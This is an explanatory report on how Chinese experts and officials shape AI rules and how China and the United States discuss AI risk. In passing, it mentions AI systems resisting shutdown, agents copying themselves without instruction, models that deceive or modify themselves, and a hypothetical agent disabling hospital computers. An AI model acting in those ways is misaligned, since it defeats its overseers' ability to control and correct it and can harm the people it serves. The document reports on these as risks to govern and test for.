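| January 2026 | Labour ministry | Promised a policy on AI and employment |
| 10 October 2026 | Li Zhong, a vice minister of labour | Announced an initiative on AI and jobs |
| 23 October 2026 | State Council's General Office | Issued guidelines with 18 tasks |

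Several official documents had dealt with the subject before Li spoke, according to Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026). Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that the October guidelines call for a mechanism to assess employment risks and for early warning of job losses. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports that they also ask officials to manage the "scope, pace, and intensity" of AI in labour-intensive industries, and encourage companies to warn workers before introducing AI on a large scale.

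The guidelines came 28 months after the taxi company's letter. In between, youth unemployment reached a record 18.9% in August 2025, according to Scanlon. Officials might have turned to AI and jobs that year even if nobody in Wuhan had complained. The outcry probably made them notice the problem earlier, and the weak job market gave them a reason to keep working on it.

Riders got a binding clause within 16 months of the magazine article, while workers who fear replacement by AI have so far received mostly guidance. Sheehan notes that the duty to label AI-generated content first appeared in rules from 2021 and became precise only in 2025, after several rounds of regulations and standards. Assessments of job risks could develop in the same way. Meanwhile, he thinks the profit motive will influence which jobs companies automate more than official encouragement will.

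### Who gets a draft changed?

The CAC publishes most of its draft rules and lets anyone comment, but it doesn't publish the comments. Brussee therefore compared drafts with final versions to see what kinds of rules changed most. Among CAC documents from 2014 to 2023, Brussee found 25 for which both versions existed.

Brussee used two measures of similarity, both running from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (an exact match). Cosine similarity compares how often each word appears in the two texts. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words found in both texts, divided by the number found in at least one. If a draft reads "providers must label images" and the final version reads "providers should label images", they share three of five distinct words, so the Jaccard score is 0.6.

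| What might lead to more changes | What Brussee found |
|---|---|
| The CAC has no strong view of its own | More change: a median Jaccard score of 0.53, against 0.78 where it had strong preferences |
| The subject is controversial with the public | No clear difference overall |
| More agencies issue the rule | More change: the correlation with similarity was −0.25 (Jaccard) or −0.38 (cosine) |
| The technology or type of rule is new | No clear difference |

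Rules on consumer protection, such as those on personal data, changed a lot, while rules on online content and cybersecurity changed little. The strength of the CAC's preferences on AI fell between those for the other two groups, because officials wanted both control and a competitive industry, and the AI rules changed considerably.

The result for the number of agencies is suggestive at best. In a sample of 25, a correlation must be about −0.40 or stronger to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The pattern became much clearer when Brussee removed one exception, a cybersecurity rule that 13 agencies issued with few changes. Still, the clause that the antitrust regulator probably added to the algorithm rules shows how such a pattern could arise.

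Counting words also can't measure how much a change to the text mattered. In a long regulation, replacing one "must" with "should" could turn a duty into advice but would barely affect the score. Because the comments are secret, Brussee also had to judge which subjects the public found controversial.

The 2023 rules on generative AI were the second most heavily changed document. In the April draft, the CAC held companies responsible for everything their systems generated and required it to be "true and accurate", which no chatbot developer could guarantee. Chinese experts published criticisms and sent them to the CAC. The CAC and six other agencies issued a much softer version 64 days after the comment period ended. The final rules exempted research and any system not offered to the public, and asked companies to take sufficient measures against forbidden content instead of guaranteeing that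 none would appear.

The public comments may have led to this, but Brussee warns that private negotiations may have continued at the same time. Companies could have argued there that falling behind the United States was itself a security risk. Sheehan's explanation is that after ChatGPT appeared, China's top leaders cared more about catching up, and the CAC adjusted to their wishes. All three could have contributed, and the two texts alone can't show how much each one did.

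Consultation can weaken some parts of a rule and strengthen others. Concordia AI compared the December 2025 draft of the rules on AI companions with the final version. The agencies narrowed the rules to services that offer continuous emotional interaction. They also dropped a requirement that a human take over the conversation in emergencies such as suicidal thoughts, and instead asked companies to contact a guardian or emergency contact. But they strengthened the protection of children, for example by requiring parental consent for users under 14.

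### Comments, consultations and conference reports

People who want to change a Chinese rule can do more than fill in an online form. In *Listening and Learning* (2024), Jessica Teets studied how civil society groups tried to influence the Charity Law, passed in 2016 and revised in 2023. She interviewed representatives of five organisations and compared the topics in successive drafts of the law with those in reports from experts' conferences.

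The groups submitted public comments, publicised their views in the media, met officials privately, and held conferences whose reports they sent to the government. Her interviewees considered the private meetings most effective and the conference reports next best. Public comments helped mainly when many people made the same point, as they did after crowdfunding scandals.

One organisation found that two articles in a later draft repeated its recommendations almost word for word. Its representative still thought that the government's own preferences mattered most and that officials would reject any proposal "too advanced for the times", however famous the organisation behind it.

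Teets could not observe the private meetings, and people invited by officials have some reason to believe that invitations matter. Charities also have less money and influence than AI companies. But her finding fits the way the CAC drafts AI rules, with many chosen experts. A safety researcher would probably achieve more by advising the bureau drafting a rule than by submitting a comment online.

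A drawback of consultations is that officials choose whom to hear. Smaller groups can attend a conference, where people can change their minds after listening to one another. The expert workshops around AI conferences could therefore give researchers without good connections a way to influence a draft, if someone writes a clear report and an official reads it.

### Advice that outsiders cannot read

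Some advice never reaches a public venue. In an internal reference report (*neican*, 内参), a scholar, journalist or think tank writes directly for leaders. The East is Read's *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases*, which presents research by the political scientist Wang Shaoguang, explains that these reports can bypass the usual bureaucratic hierarchy.

*Dig Deep and Reach Wide* (Zhao 2022) draws on interviews with 18 officials, scholars and university administrators about the system for sending reports to leaders. A typical report is about 6,000 words long. Its author describes a problem, proposes a solution and says who should carry it out. The Party's General Office selects reports and compiles them into internal journals for the leaders. A leader who wants action writes a comment, or *pishi* (批示), on the report.

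A comment can set several ministries to work, but its wording matters. One scholar received two comments. The first was an instruction to a named official to have a particular department deal with the issue, and an investigation soon followed. The second was a request for "the relevant departments to study" the report, and little happened. An official told Zhao that tens of thousands of reports arrive each year and that the core leader comments on a few hundred.

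Universities submitted 8,166 advisory reports in 2011 and 25,805 in 2019, and government bodies accepted just under half of those submitted over the whole period. Some institutions pay authors up to 100,000 yuan for a report that draws a comment from a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's innermost leadership. By comparison, academics earned an average of 90,000 to 120,000 yuan a year in 2018. Such a comment can also count as much towards promotion as an article in a top journal.

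The Party tolerates more criticism in internal reports because they are secret, so a scientist who is cautious in public may have warned a minister much more bluntly. Published debate may therefore understate how worried Chinese experts are. Outsiders also cannot see what a leader wrote in reply.

The opposite error is also possible. The General Office wants short, practical reports on subjects that leaders already consider urgent, so an author who wants a bonus has little reason to write about a danger that may be ten years away. A professor may publish an alarming essay on superintelligence but send officials a report about data leaks. Public articles can also come late, since state media, according to Sheehan, sometimes prepare readers for a decision and sometimes explain one that officials have already made.

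Nobody outside the system knows how many reports concern AI risk. The university figures come from a database for the humanities and social sciences, so they probably leave out much of what computer scientists write. The figures show that scholars send officials many private reports, but they don't cover what those reports say about AI.

### The AI law that scholars keep drafting

A few months after ChatGPT's release, the State Council announced that it would work towards an AI law. By August 2023 DigiChina had gathered specialists to analyse a draft by legal scholars. By April 2026 at least three groups had written drafts, at CASS, the China University of Political Science and Law, and Nanjing University. These drafts are academic proposals rather than government bills.

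The drafts reflect different views of what kind of law China needs. Concordia AI reports that the first two run to about 30 pages each and try to cover AI comprehensively. The Nanjing group's 13-page version, which appeared in April 2026, sets out principles and leaves the details to later rules. Its lead author, Chen Kun, had earlier proposed a basic law and three others, on risk, innovation and the use of AI by public bodies.

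The Nanjing scholars propose banning uses such as terrorism, the manipulation of minors and large-scale unlawful surveillance. They would treat AI in hiring, health care, courts and critical infrastructure as high-risk, give rights to people affected by AI, and limit how the state itself uses AI. The limits on the state would be new because, as Sheehan observes, the existing rules protect citizens from companies but not from the party-state. Their effect would depend on what officials count as "unlawful".

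The same month, two articles in state media argued that the time was not right for a single AI law because it would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology. In July, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) introduced interviews with legal scholars by saying that China intended to speed up AI legislation. In November, the NDRC, the state planning agency, promised at a press conference to work faster on a comprehensive law. Caixin noted the next day that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

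Regulators find it much easier to deal with one application at a time. The CAC can issue rules within its own field, while a general law needs the legislature and the cooperation of ministries with different aims. Legislators can also add AI provisions to existing laws. In August 2026 they reviewed a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

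A proposal that makes no progress for years may still appear in a narrower rule. Liu Deliang, a legal scholar and policy entrepreneur, called for a registry of algorithms in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment he had found through a Baidu advertisement. Liu was still arguing for more disclosure in 2019, and the CAC created a registry in its 2021 rules. Sheehan cannot tell whether the CAC took the idea from Liu. Another expert had told the CAC about New York City's directory of the algorithms city agencies used.

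### Which route is open to frontier risk?

Delivery riders could describe their working day to a journalist and actresses could recognise their own faces, but no Chinese citizen can yet say that a runaway AI system has taken their job or injured their child.

| | Delivery riders | Deepfakes | Robotaxis and jobs | Frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could complain** | Riders | People whose faces others copied | Taxi drivers and companies | No clear group of victims |
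| **What drew attention** | A magazine article | A viral video and an app | A public letter and a minor accident | Experiments and scientists' warnings |
| **Who shaped the response** | Sociologists, journalists and several agencies | A CAICT-led committee, Tencent and the CAC | Economic planners and standards writers | Scientists and standards writers |
| **Result so far** | A binding clause | Binding rules | Guidelines and a voluntary standard | Voluntary frameworks and planned standards |

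Experts have nevertheless made considerable progress on the subject, as TC260's successive frameworks show. The difficult step is turning voluntary guidance into a requirement. The algorithm registry offers a precedent, because it changed from a filing system into something close to a licensing system without a new law. At first companies only had to file some information about their algorithms. After ChatGPT's release, officials began to withhold acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe, and in October 2023 a draft standard specified tests. For example, more than 90% of a model's answers to politically and socially sensitive questions had to be acceptable.

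Regulators could add tests for dangerous abilities in the same way, to check, for example, whether a model helps users make a biological weapon or resists being shut down. But the generative AI rules apply only to services offered to the public, so a company could train a highly capable model and use it for its own research without submitting it to any such test. That gap matters more for loss of control than for censorship, because a model can cause trouble inside the company before anyone outside uses it.

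Frontier risk could also enter the rules as part of a more familiar problem, agent security, much as riders' rights entered rules that the CAC had started writing to control the news. OpenClaw gave many people direct experience of an AI agent with too much access to their computers. In its report on agents, TC260 proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. Limits on what an agent may do without permission would protect users from data leaks now and could help prevent loss of control later.

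China may adopt broader standards. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of reports by Bloomberg and others, describes plans for standards that would cover AI systems from development onwards and address the danger of AI escaping human control. If regulators made the standards compulsory, they could close the gap for models that companies do not release. The reports give no timetable.

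Companies can argue that strict requirements would help the United States, an argument that worked in 2023, when the CAC softened its rules on generative AI. Millions of angry readers pushed for stricter rules on the riders' behalf. The people pushing for rules on frontier risk are mostly scientists and standards writers, and some of them work for institutions that also want Chinese AI to succeed.

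An accident could change this quickly, and even a small one might be enough. The pedestrian in Wuhan was not badly hurt, and Face Change Bro's video lasted only a few moments. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers for a day, officials would want a rule within months. The hurried rules that followed the Zao app were vague about what they covered and how companies should label fabricated content. Scientists who had already written and tested a standard for stopping an agent could offer officials a better starting point.

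## How do Chinese and foreign experts and officials discuss AI risk?

Chinese and foreign scientists have met privately since 2023 and signed joint statements about catastrophic risks from AI. The Chinese and American governments have agreed on much less. In 2024 they affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. For most of the other AI agreements that officials have announced, the only evidence is one government's statement.

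A few Chinese experts, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, both sign statements with foreign scientists and advise their own government. They also built CnAISDA, the network that represents China among the world's AI safety institutes.

### Private dialogues

The best-known private channel is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings where Chinese and Western scientists discuss the most severe risks and then publish a statement in their own names. Turing Award winner Andrew Yao is one of the main conveners. The first statement, from Oxford in October 2023, called in general terms for coordinated global action to prevent "uncontrolled frontier AI development from posing unacceptable risks to humanity", as Singer and colleagues report.

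Participants at the next meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, were more specific and proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or greatly help someone build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they turned to what governments should do, including preparing together for emergencies. The warning about deceptive AI that Yao and Geoffrey Hinton signed in Shanghai in July 2025 came from the same series of meetings.

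Red lines are more useful to engineers than general warnings because it is possible to test whether a system crosses them. In 2025, for example, Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether agents would copy themselves without being told to, though there is no evidence that the Beijing meeting prompted the experiment.

People who accept invitations to such meetings probably already take catastrophic risk seriously, so the statements are poor evidence of what Chinese scientists in general believe, but better evidence of what a prominent one can safely sign. Yao has been at least as blunt at home. At WAIC in 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

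Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), headed by former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, concentrates on AI and national security. It has long held dialogues on the subject with American think tanks. Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl wrote about this work for one of them, the Brookings Institution, in April 2024, a month before the Chinese and American governments first met to discuss AI. Hass had worked on China at Barack Obama's National Security Council, and Kahl had been a senior Pentagon official under Joe Biden. So some of the nominally private experts on both sides had recently been officials or might become officials again.

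### Who takes part

Four Chinese names recur in the account by Singer and colleagues.

| | Work with foreign experts | Ties to the Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| **Andrew Yao** | Convenes IDAIS; co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* on extreme AI risks | Received a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping |
| **Xue Lan** | Signed two of the first three IDAIS statements; co-wrote the same article | Advises the State Council; chaired an advisory body for the science ministry |
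| **Fu Ying** | Leads the centre that holds dialogues with American think tanks | Former vice foreign minister |
| **Zeng Yi** | Signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI; contributed to the International AI Safety Report | Sits on a national committee on AI governance |

A foreign official might hear Xue at Bernie Sanders's panel, read Xue's name under an IDAIS statement and meet Xue again in Shanghai. The official would be wrong to count these as three separate signs of Chinese concern, because they involve the same person. But Xue is unusually well placed to pass on what foreigners say, because Xue advises China's cabinet and few others at these meetings do.

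### How CnAISDA came about

All four helped build CnAISDA, and the idea for it came partly from abroad. Britain caused controversy by inviting China to its summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China, the United States, the European Union, Britain and 25 other countries signed a declaration there that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States also used the summit to announce the first government AI safety institutes. Chinese experts who wanted to work with those institutes had no equivalent body.

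According to Singer and colleagues, there was no sign that China would create an AI safety institute until a conference at the Beijing Academy of AI in June 2024. The American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject there, and several Chinese panellists responded with enthusiasm. A month later the Party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI *anquan* (a word that can mean safety or security), and some people took this as encouragement.

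Several groups then competed for the role. Institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites claiming to represent a Chinese safety institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In September he showed a slide at the United Nations about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. Months went by without an official announcement.

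CnAISDA finally launched in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Its founders made it a network of existing institutions, which avoided choosing one over the others. Canada, France and India had also chosen networks, but France and India didn't mention losing control of advanced AI when they announced theirs, whereas CnAISDA kept the earlier British and American emphasis on catastrophic risk.

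Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. CCID, the industry ministry's other think tank, is a surprising member because it had played only a small part in international discussions of AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID may provide administrative support, as it does for industry associations, or may advocate for economic development.

#### A network for foreign visitors

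CnAISDA's listed address and phone number are both at Tsinghua. When Singer and colleagues examined it in mid-2025, its website was only in English, and it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its main job was to represent China in discussions abroad, and it showed few signs of testing anything. The British institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

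The government's role in CnAISDA is unclear. Fu wrote in the *South China Morning Post* that it had been "established with government support", but did not name a department. Singer and colleagues think the support may have come from the NDRC. Fu's position is informal. She announced the network in Paris and became its public champion, yet its website did not mention her.

Even CnAISDA's name depends on the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. The proposals it presented in Paris, which Singer and colleagues reproduce in both languages, show a similar difference. In the English text, CnAISDA wants to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. In the Chinese text, it wants early warnings about such systems but does not mention thresholds. The English version is more demanding because someone has to define a threshold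 in advance. The difference may only reflect a loose translation, but foreign negotiators would benefit from reading both versions.

Singer and colleagues conclude that the founders are sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, while the government probably backed them mainly to gain a place in international discussions. The network's design supports this view of the government's motive, because a government that mainly wanted to find out whether its own models were dangerous would have started by hiring testers.

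Foreign governments and institutes may still not talk to China's representative body. The US government has put the Beijing Academy of AI on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. This listing could discourage contact with the network. Other countries have fewer difficulties. Singapore has worked with the academy on adversarial testing of AI systems, and the British institute has approached Chinese organisations.

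CnAISDA's founders also disagree with some of their foreign allies. In the article announcing the network, Fu challenged Yoshua Bengio's warnings about releasing powerful models for anyone to download. She accepted that open models might be easier to misuse, but argued that openness also helps people find problems.

Singer and colleagues expected CnAISDA to matter mainly by giving its members more influence at home. Some members have since taken on important domestic work, such as Zhou Bowen's role at TC260 and CAICT's planned tests for loss of control. But they do this work in their own institutions' names, and they might have taken it on without the network.

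### Talks between the Chinese and American governments

After most of these meetings, each government published its own account. The table separates what both governments put in writing from what only one reported.

| Date | Who met | In writing from both | From one side only |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials, in Geneva | That they had held constructive talks on AI | US: concern about misuse of AI, including by China. China: objections to American restrictions |
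| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, in Lima | People should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi, in Beijing | No agreement on AI | China: an agreement to hold an AI dialogue. US, in interviews: plans for an AI "protocol" |
| September 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, in New York; then Trump and Xi, in Washington | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | US: an agreement to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI" |
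| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, in Shenzhen | No agreement on military AI | US: an agreement that people must take part in military decisions made with AI |

#### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that Beijing at first gave American proposals to discuss AI safety the "cold shoulder". Chinese officials were unhappy about export controls. They gradually concluded that putting AI on the leaders' agenda had few downsides for them, and that other countries expected the two powers to lead.

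The first talks on AI between the American and Chinese governments took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They produced no joint statement and no project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. The foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese delegation, with support from the science ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the industry ministry.

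Americans have complained about that choice since. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes US technical experts who wanted to discuss extreme risks and Chinese foreign policy experts who wanted fewer export controls. A China specialist quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) said that Beijing had used the talks mainly to gather information about the United States. These complaints come from one side and seem a little too sweeping, since the list of agencies shows that China's AI regulators were represented in Geneva, although diplomats spoke for the delegation.

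Six months later, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The commitment is narrow, since either country could still use AI to detect an incoming missile or to advise the person who decides how to respond. But it was the first time the two leaders had formally agreed on a limit to what AI should do, and Chinese specialists still treat it as something to build on.

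That autumn, both governments had indicated that a second round of talks was likely, according to AI Safety in China. Instead, formal discussion of AI risk stopped for two years. The new Trump administration had little interest in the subject, and Vice President JD Vance mocked it. Xi was more encouraging when he met Trump in autumn 2025, saying that the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields, according to Concordia AI.

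#### Beijing, May 2026

Gewirtz believes that the administration changed its mind because of Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials in spring 2026. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials first suspected American hype or an excuse to restrict Chinese access. Later they feared that American companies would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure remained exposed. Matt Sheehan had heard conflicting accounts from people who deal with the Chinese bureaucracy. Some officials considered Mythos one more cyber problem, while others seemed shaken.

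Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers 200 Boeing aircraft and more than 400 beef plants but does not mention AI. On 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman answering a question about the visit announced that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

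The Americans confirmed this only in interviews, and not very consistently. Trump told Fox News that guardrails "could be" possible but were hard to agree on while the two countries were competing. Bessent was much more enthusiastic, calling the planned talks one of the visit's three most important achievements, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. He wanted the talks to stop powerful models from reaching "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. The Chinese announcement gave no details of what the talks would cover.

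Bessent's involvement also changed who was in charge. Fudan University's AI governance centre, citing Reuters, noted that the two countries' trade negotiators were now the main coordinators on AI. They meet often, so the talks were less likely to lapse as they had after Geneva. But they also bargain over tariffs and chips, and might be tempted to make concessions on one subject in exchange for gains on another.

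Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, or by mid-July at the latest. The former American diplomat Jay Kimmel wrote in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* that details were still "scant" as the next summit approached.

#### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent met He Lifeng in New York in the week of Xi's visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry then announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). By "first", the ministry evidently meant the first since the May agreement, not counting the earlier talks in Geneva. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

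Trump's public position was quite different. On the morning of 24 September he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later Xi stood beside him and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

The written statements of 26 September were closer to Bessent's position. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' almost identical passages on AI. Each government announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in or by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Bessent had spoken of national security incidents, but neither passage uses those words or defines an incident.

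The most visible difference is in what the two governments call their dialogue on AI. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because Trump dislikes the term AI, while China announced an "AI Dialogue". The White House said that the two leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government did not use it in its English statement. The White House uses the term to mean AI in general. Researchers use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, so the American text could mislead them into thinking that the two governments had set up a hotline for AI that escapes human control.

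#### Shenzhen, November 2026

The two presidents met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

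Afterwards Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This would go well beyond the Lima commitment, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. The Lima commitment is the safer guide to what both governments have accepted until one publishes the wording of the new agreement and the other confirms it.

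China has meanwhile set up a channel that does not include the United States. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. One founding member, Pakistan, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as criticism of American chip controls.

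### How ideas move between experts and officials

The call to keep AI "under human control" shows how hard it is to trace an idea. Roytburg suggests that Xi was borrowing the UN's language in Washington, because his words closely matched what speakers had told the Security Council the day before. But Xi had no need to borrow it, since the advisory body that Xue chaired for China's science ministry had called for AI to be "always under human control" in 2021. Bengio's version at the Security Council was also stricter than Xi's. He wanted AI that "demonstrably" remains under control, which would require developers to prove it to someone, whereas Xi did not mention proof.

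The idea for the incident channel could have come from several people. In May 2026 Xiao Qian of CISS recommended a way for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan's AI governance centre made a similar proposal two days later. Bessent presented incident notification as an American idea. The day before the Washington summit began in earnest, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the Security Council for a global alert system. Xiao and Cai had publicly accepted the idea four months before the governments did. Support from such well-connected Chinese experts would have made it easier for He Lifeng to agree, though their articles do not prove that Chinese officials took the idea from them.

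Ideas are easier to trace through scientific reports because authors cite their sources. After the Bletchley summit, the British government asked Bengio to lead the International AI Safety Report. Zeng and the former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin advised on it, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped to write it. In May 2026 CICIR, whose analysts advise Chinese security officials, cited the report in an essay arguing that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises.

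Companies have also brought ideas home from abroad. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers promised to define levels of risk at which they would take action. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time. That December, an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry published the domestic *anquan* pledge, which 17 companies signed, although they may not have been promising the same thing as the companies in Seoul.

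The influence of CnAISDA's founders on the top leadership is harder to establish. Two months after the network launched, the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Singer and colleagues see this as a sign that the founders may be influencing China's leaders. But the Politburo has many other advisers, including Zheng Nanning, who gave the briefing that day.

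Experts can also keep discussing a subject when governments are not. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the government talks, which had stopped after Geneva, to resume. In Munich the following month, Fu urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. Neither could commit Beijing to anything, but American officials could learn from them that a new proposal might be received better than the first.

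## Do these venues make international agreement more likely?

China's venues for discussing AI risk make it more likely that countries will agree to limited steps, such as comparing safety tests or warning each other about accidents. Agreements to slow AI development remain unlikely. When several American AI leaders renewed calls for a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and President Trump attacked efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy". Lee points out that neither government agreed to a slowdown at that month's summit.

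### Do Chinese specialists already know the risks?

Calvin Duff argued in AI Frontiers that Chinese coverage of Western essays on superintelligence could save negotiators time. Many technically minded people in China have already read about how AI could escape human control, so Duff expects participants in official and private talks won't need to explain the basic dangers to each other and can soon discuss what governments should do.

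But more than half of Duff's sources left out the rivalry between the United States and China. A reader of Wallstreetcn's Chinese translation of Dario Amodei's essay would learn about runaway AI but not that Amodei singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. That reader might mistake his opposition to chip sales for ordinary commercial competition.

Professional negotiators are unlikely to make that mistake, because they hear about export controls constantly. A bigger problem for Duff's argument is that AI Era's readers may not be the people who attend the talks. Duff limits the claim to "tech-literate participants", and at the Geneva talks in 2024 diplomats spoke for China.

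People who know about a danger can also draw opposite conclusions from it. One reader of "AI 2027" might want a treaty, while another might decide that China has to win the race.

### What the two countries' documents have in common

Two studies have compared what Chinese and American experts, officials and companies say about AI risk. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements about the most severe dangers. For the Chinese statements, they searched for the term for artificial general intelligence, then for related terms they came across, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They prioritized officials and the scholars likely to advise them. For the American statements, they focused on politicians and on experts who had testified before Congress.

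People in both countries had warned about AI that escapes human control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly makes itself more capable. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that such an explosion would be catastrophic by default. In early 2024, TC260 told companies to be cautious about models that could deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. It also told them, in the same document, to suspend any user who entered forbidden content three times in a row or five times in a day.

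China and the United States also wanted to cooperate in different ways. The Chinese government supported UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI, while a bill in the US Senate proposed alliances with "like-minded" countries.

Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so they were almost certain to find concern on both sides. They did not score how much the statements overlapped. Their collection shows that influential people in both countries have expressed similar fears, but it can't show how common those fears are.

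Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) worked more systematically in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, standards, company white papers and the technical papers that companies publish with new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side said domestically.

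The researchers labeled 430 passages by the risk or governance method each concerned. Two of them then separately judged how much the countries agreed on each subject and resolved their own disagreements through discussion. They called the overlap strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if some agreed but there were important differences, and weak if most of it pointed to different understandings or priorities.

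| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; systems are unreliable | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Systems fail in unusual conditions; bias; people can't interpret models; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; registration or licensing; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses |
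| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data or computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The two countries agreed most on the least contentious subjects. On dangerous capabilities, they sometimes used similar words for different tests. CAICT checked what models said about hazardous chemicals, but classed this as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. American officials wanted to know how much more a model would help someone build a weapon than the internet already does. Even if a model refused every question on CAICT's list, they still wouldn't know how much it could help.

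A venue can also drop a promising topic. TC260 mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons in a 2024 version of a standard, then removed the reference from a later draft.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommended different topics for different kinds of talks:

- **Governments** could discuss how to test models for abilities that threaten national security, and how to keep advanced models away from criminals and terrorists.
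- **Standards experts** could discuss the reliability and adversarial testing of commercial products.
- **Companies** could work on watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated content.
- **Private experts** could compare ideas for registering models, setting thresholds for computing power and using AI to test other AI.

This division suits China's venues. TC260 and CAICT already work on product tests, and their engineers would probably need less political approval to compare testing methods than diplomats would need to discuss weapons.

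The results describe 2024 better than 2026. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from an order by President Biden that Trump has since rescinded. TC260 has meanwhile written much more about loss of control. A new comparison might find more Chinese and less American material on dangerous capabilities.

Siddiqui and colleagues also warn that the subjects with the most common ground may not be the most valuable to discuss. For example, both governments may agree that a chatbot should tell users it is a chatbot, but gain very little from a meeting about it.

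### Can well-connected experts deliver an agreement?

Chinese and American experts can meet fairly easily. In October 2026, a delegation from Concordia AI visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and briefed its technical staff (Maxwell 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*). R. David Edelman, an American, has spent seven years in a private dialogue with Chinese experts on AI and national security. In an interview for Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he discussed the value of continuing such talks while the two countries compete. Someone who has attended such talks for years can recognise when a Chinese colleague says something new.

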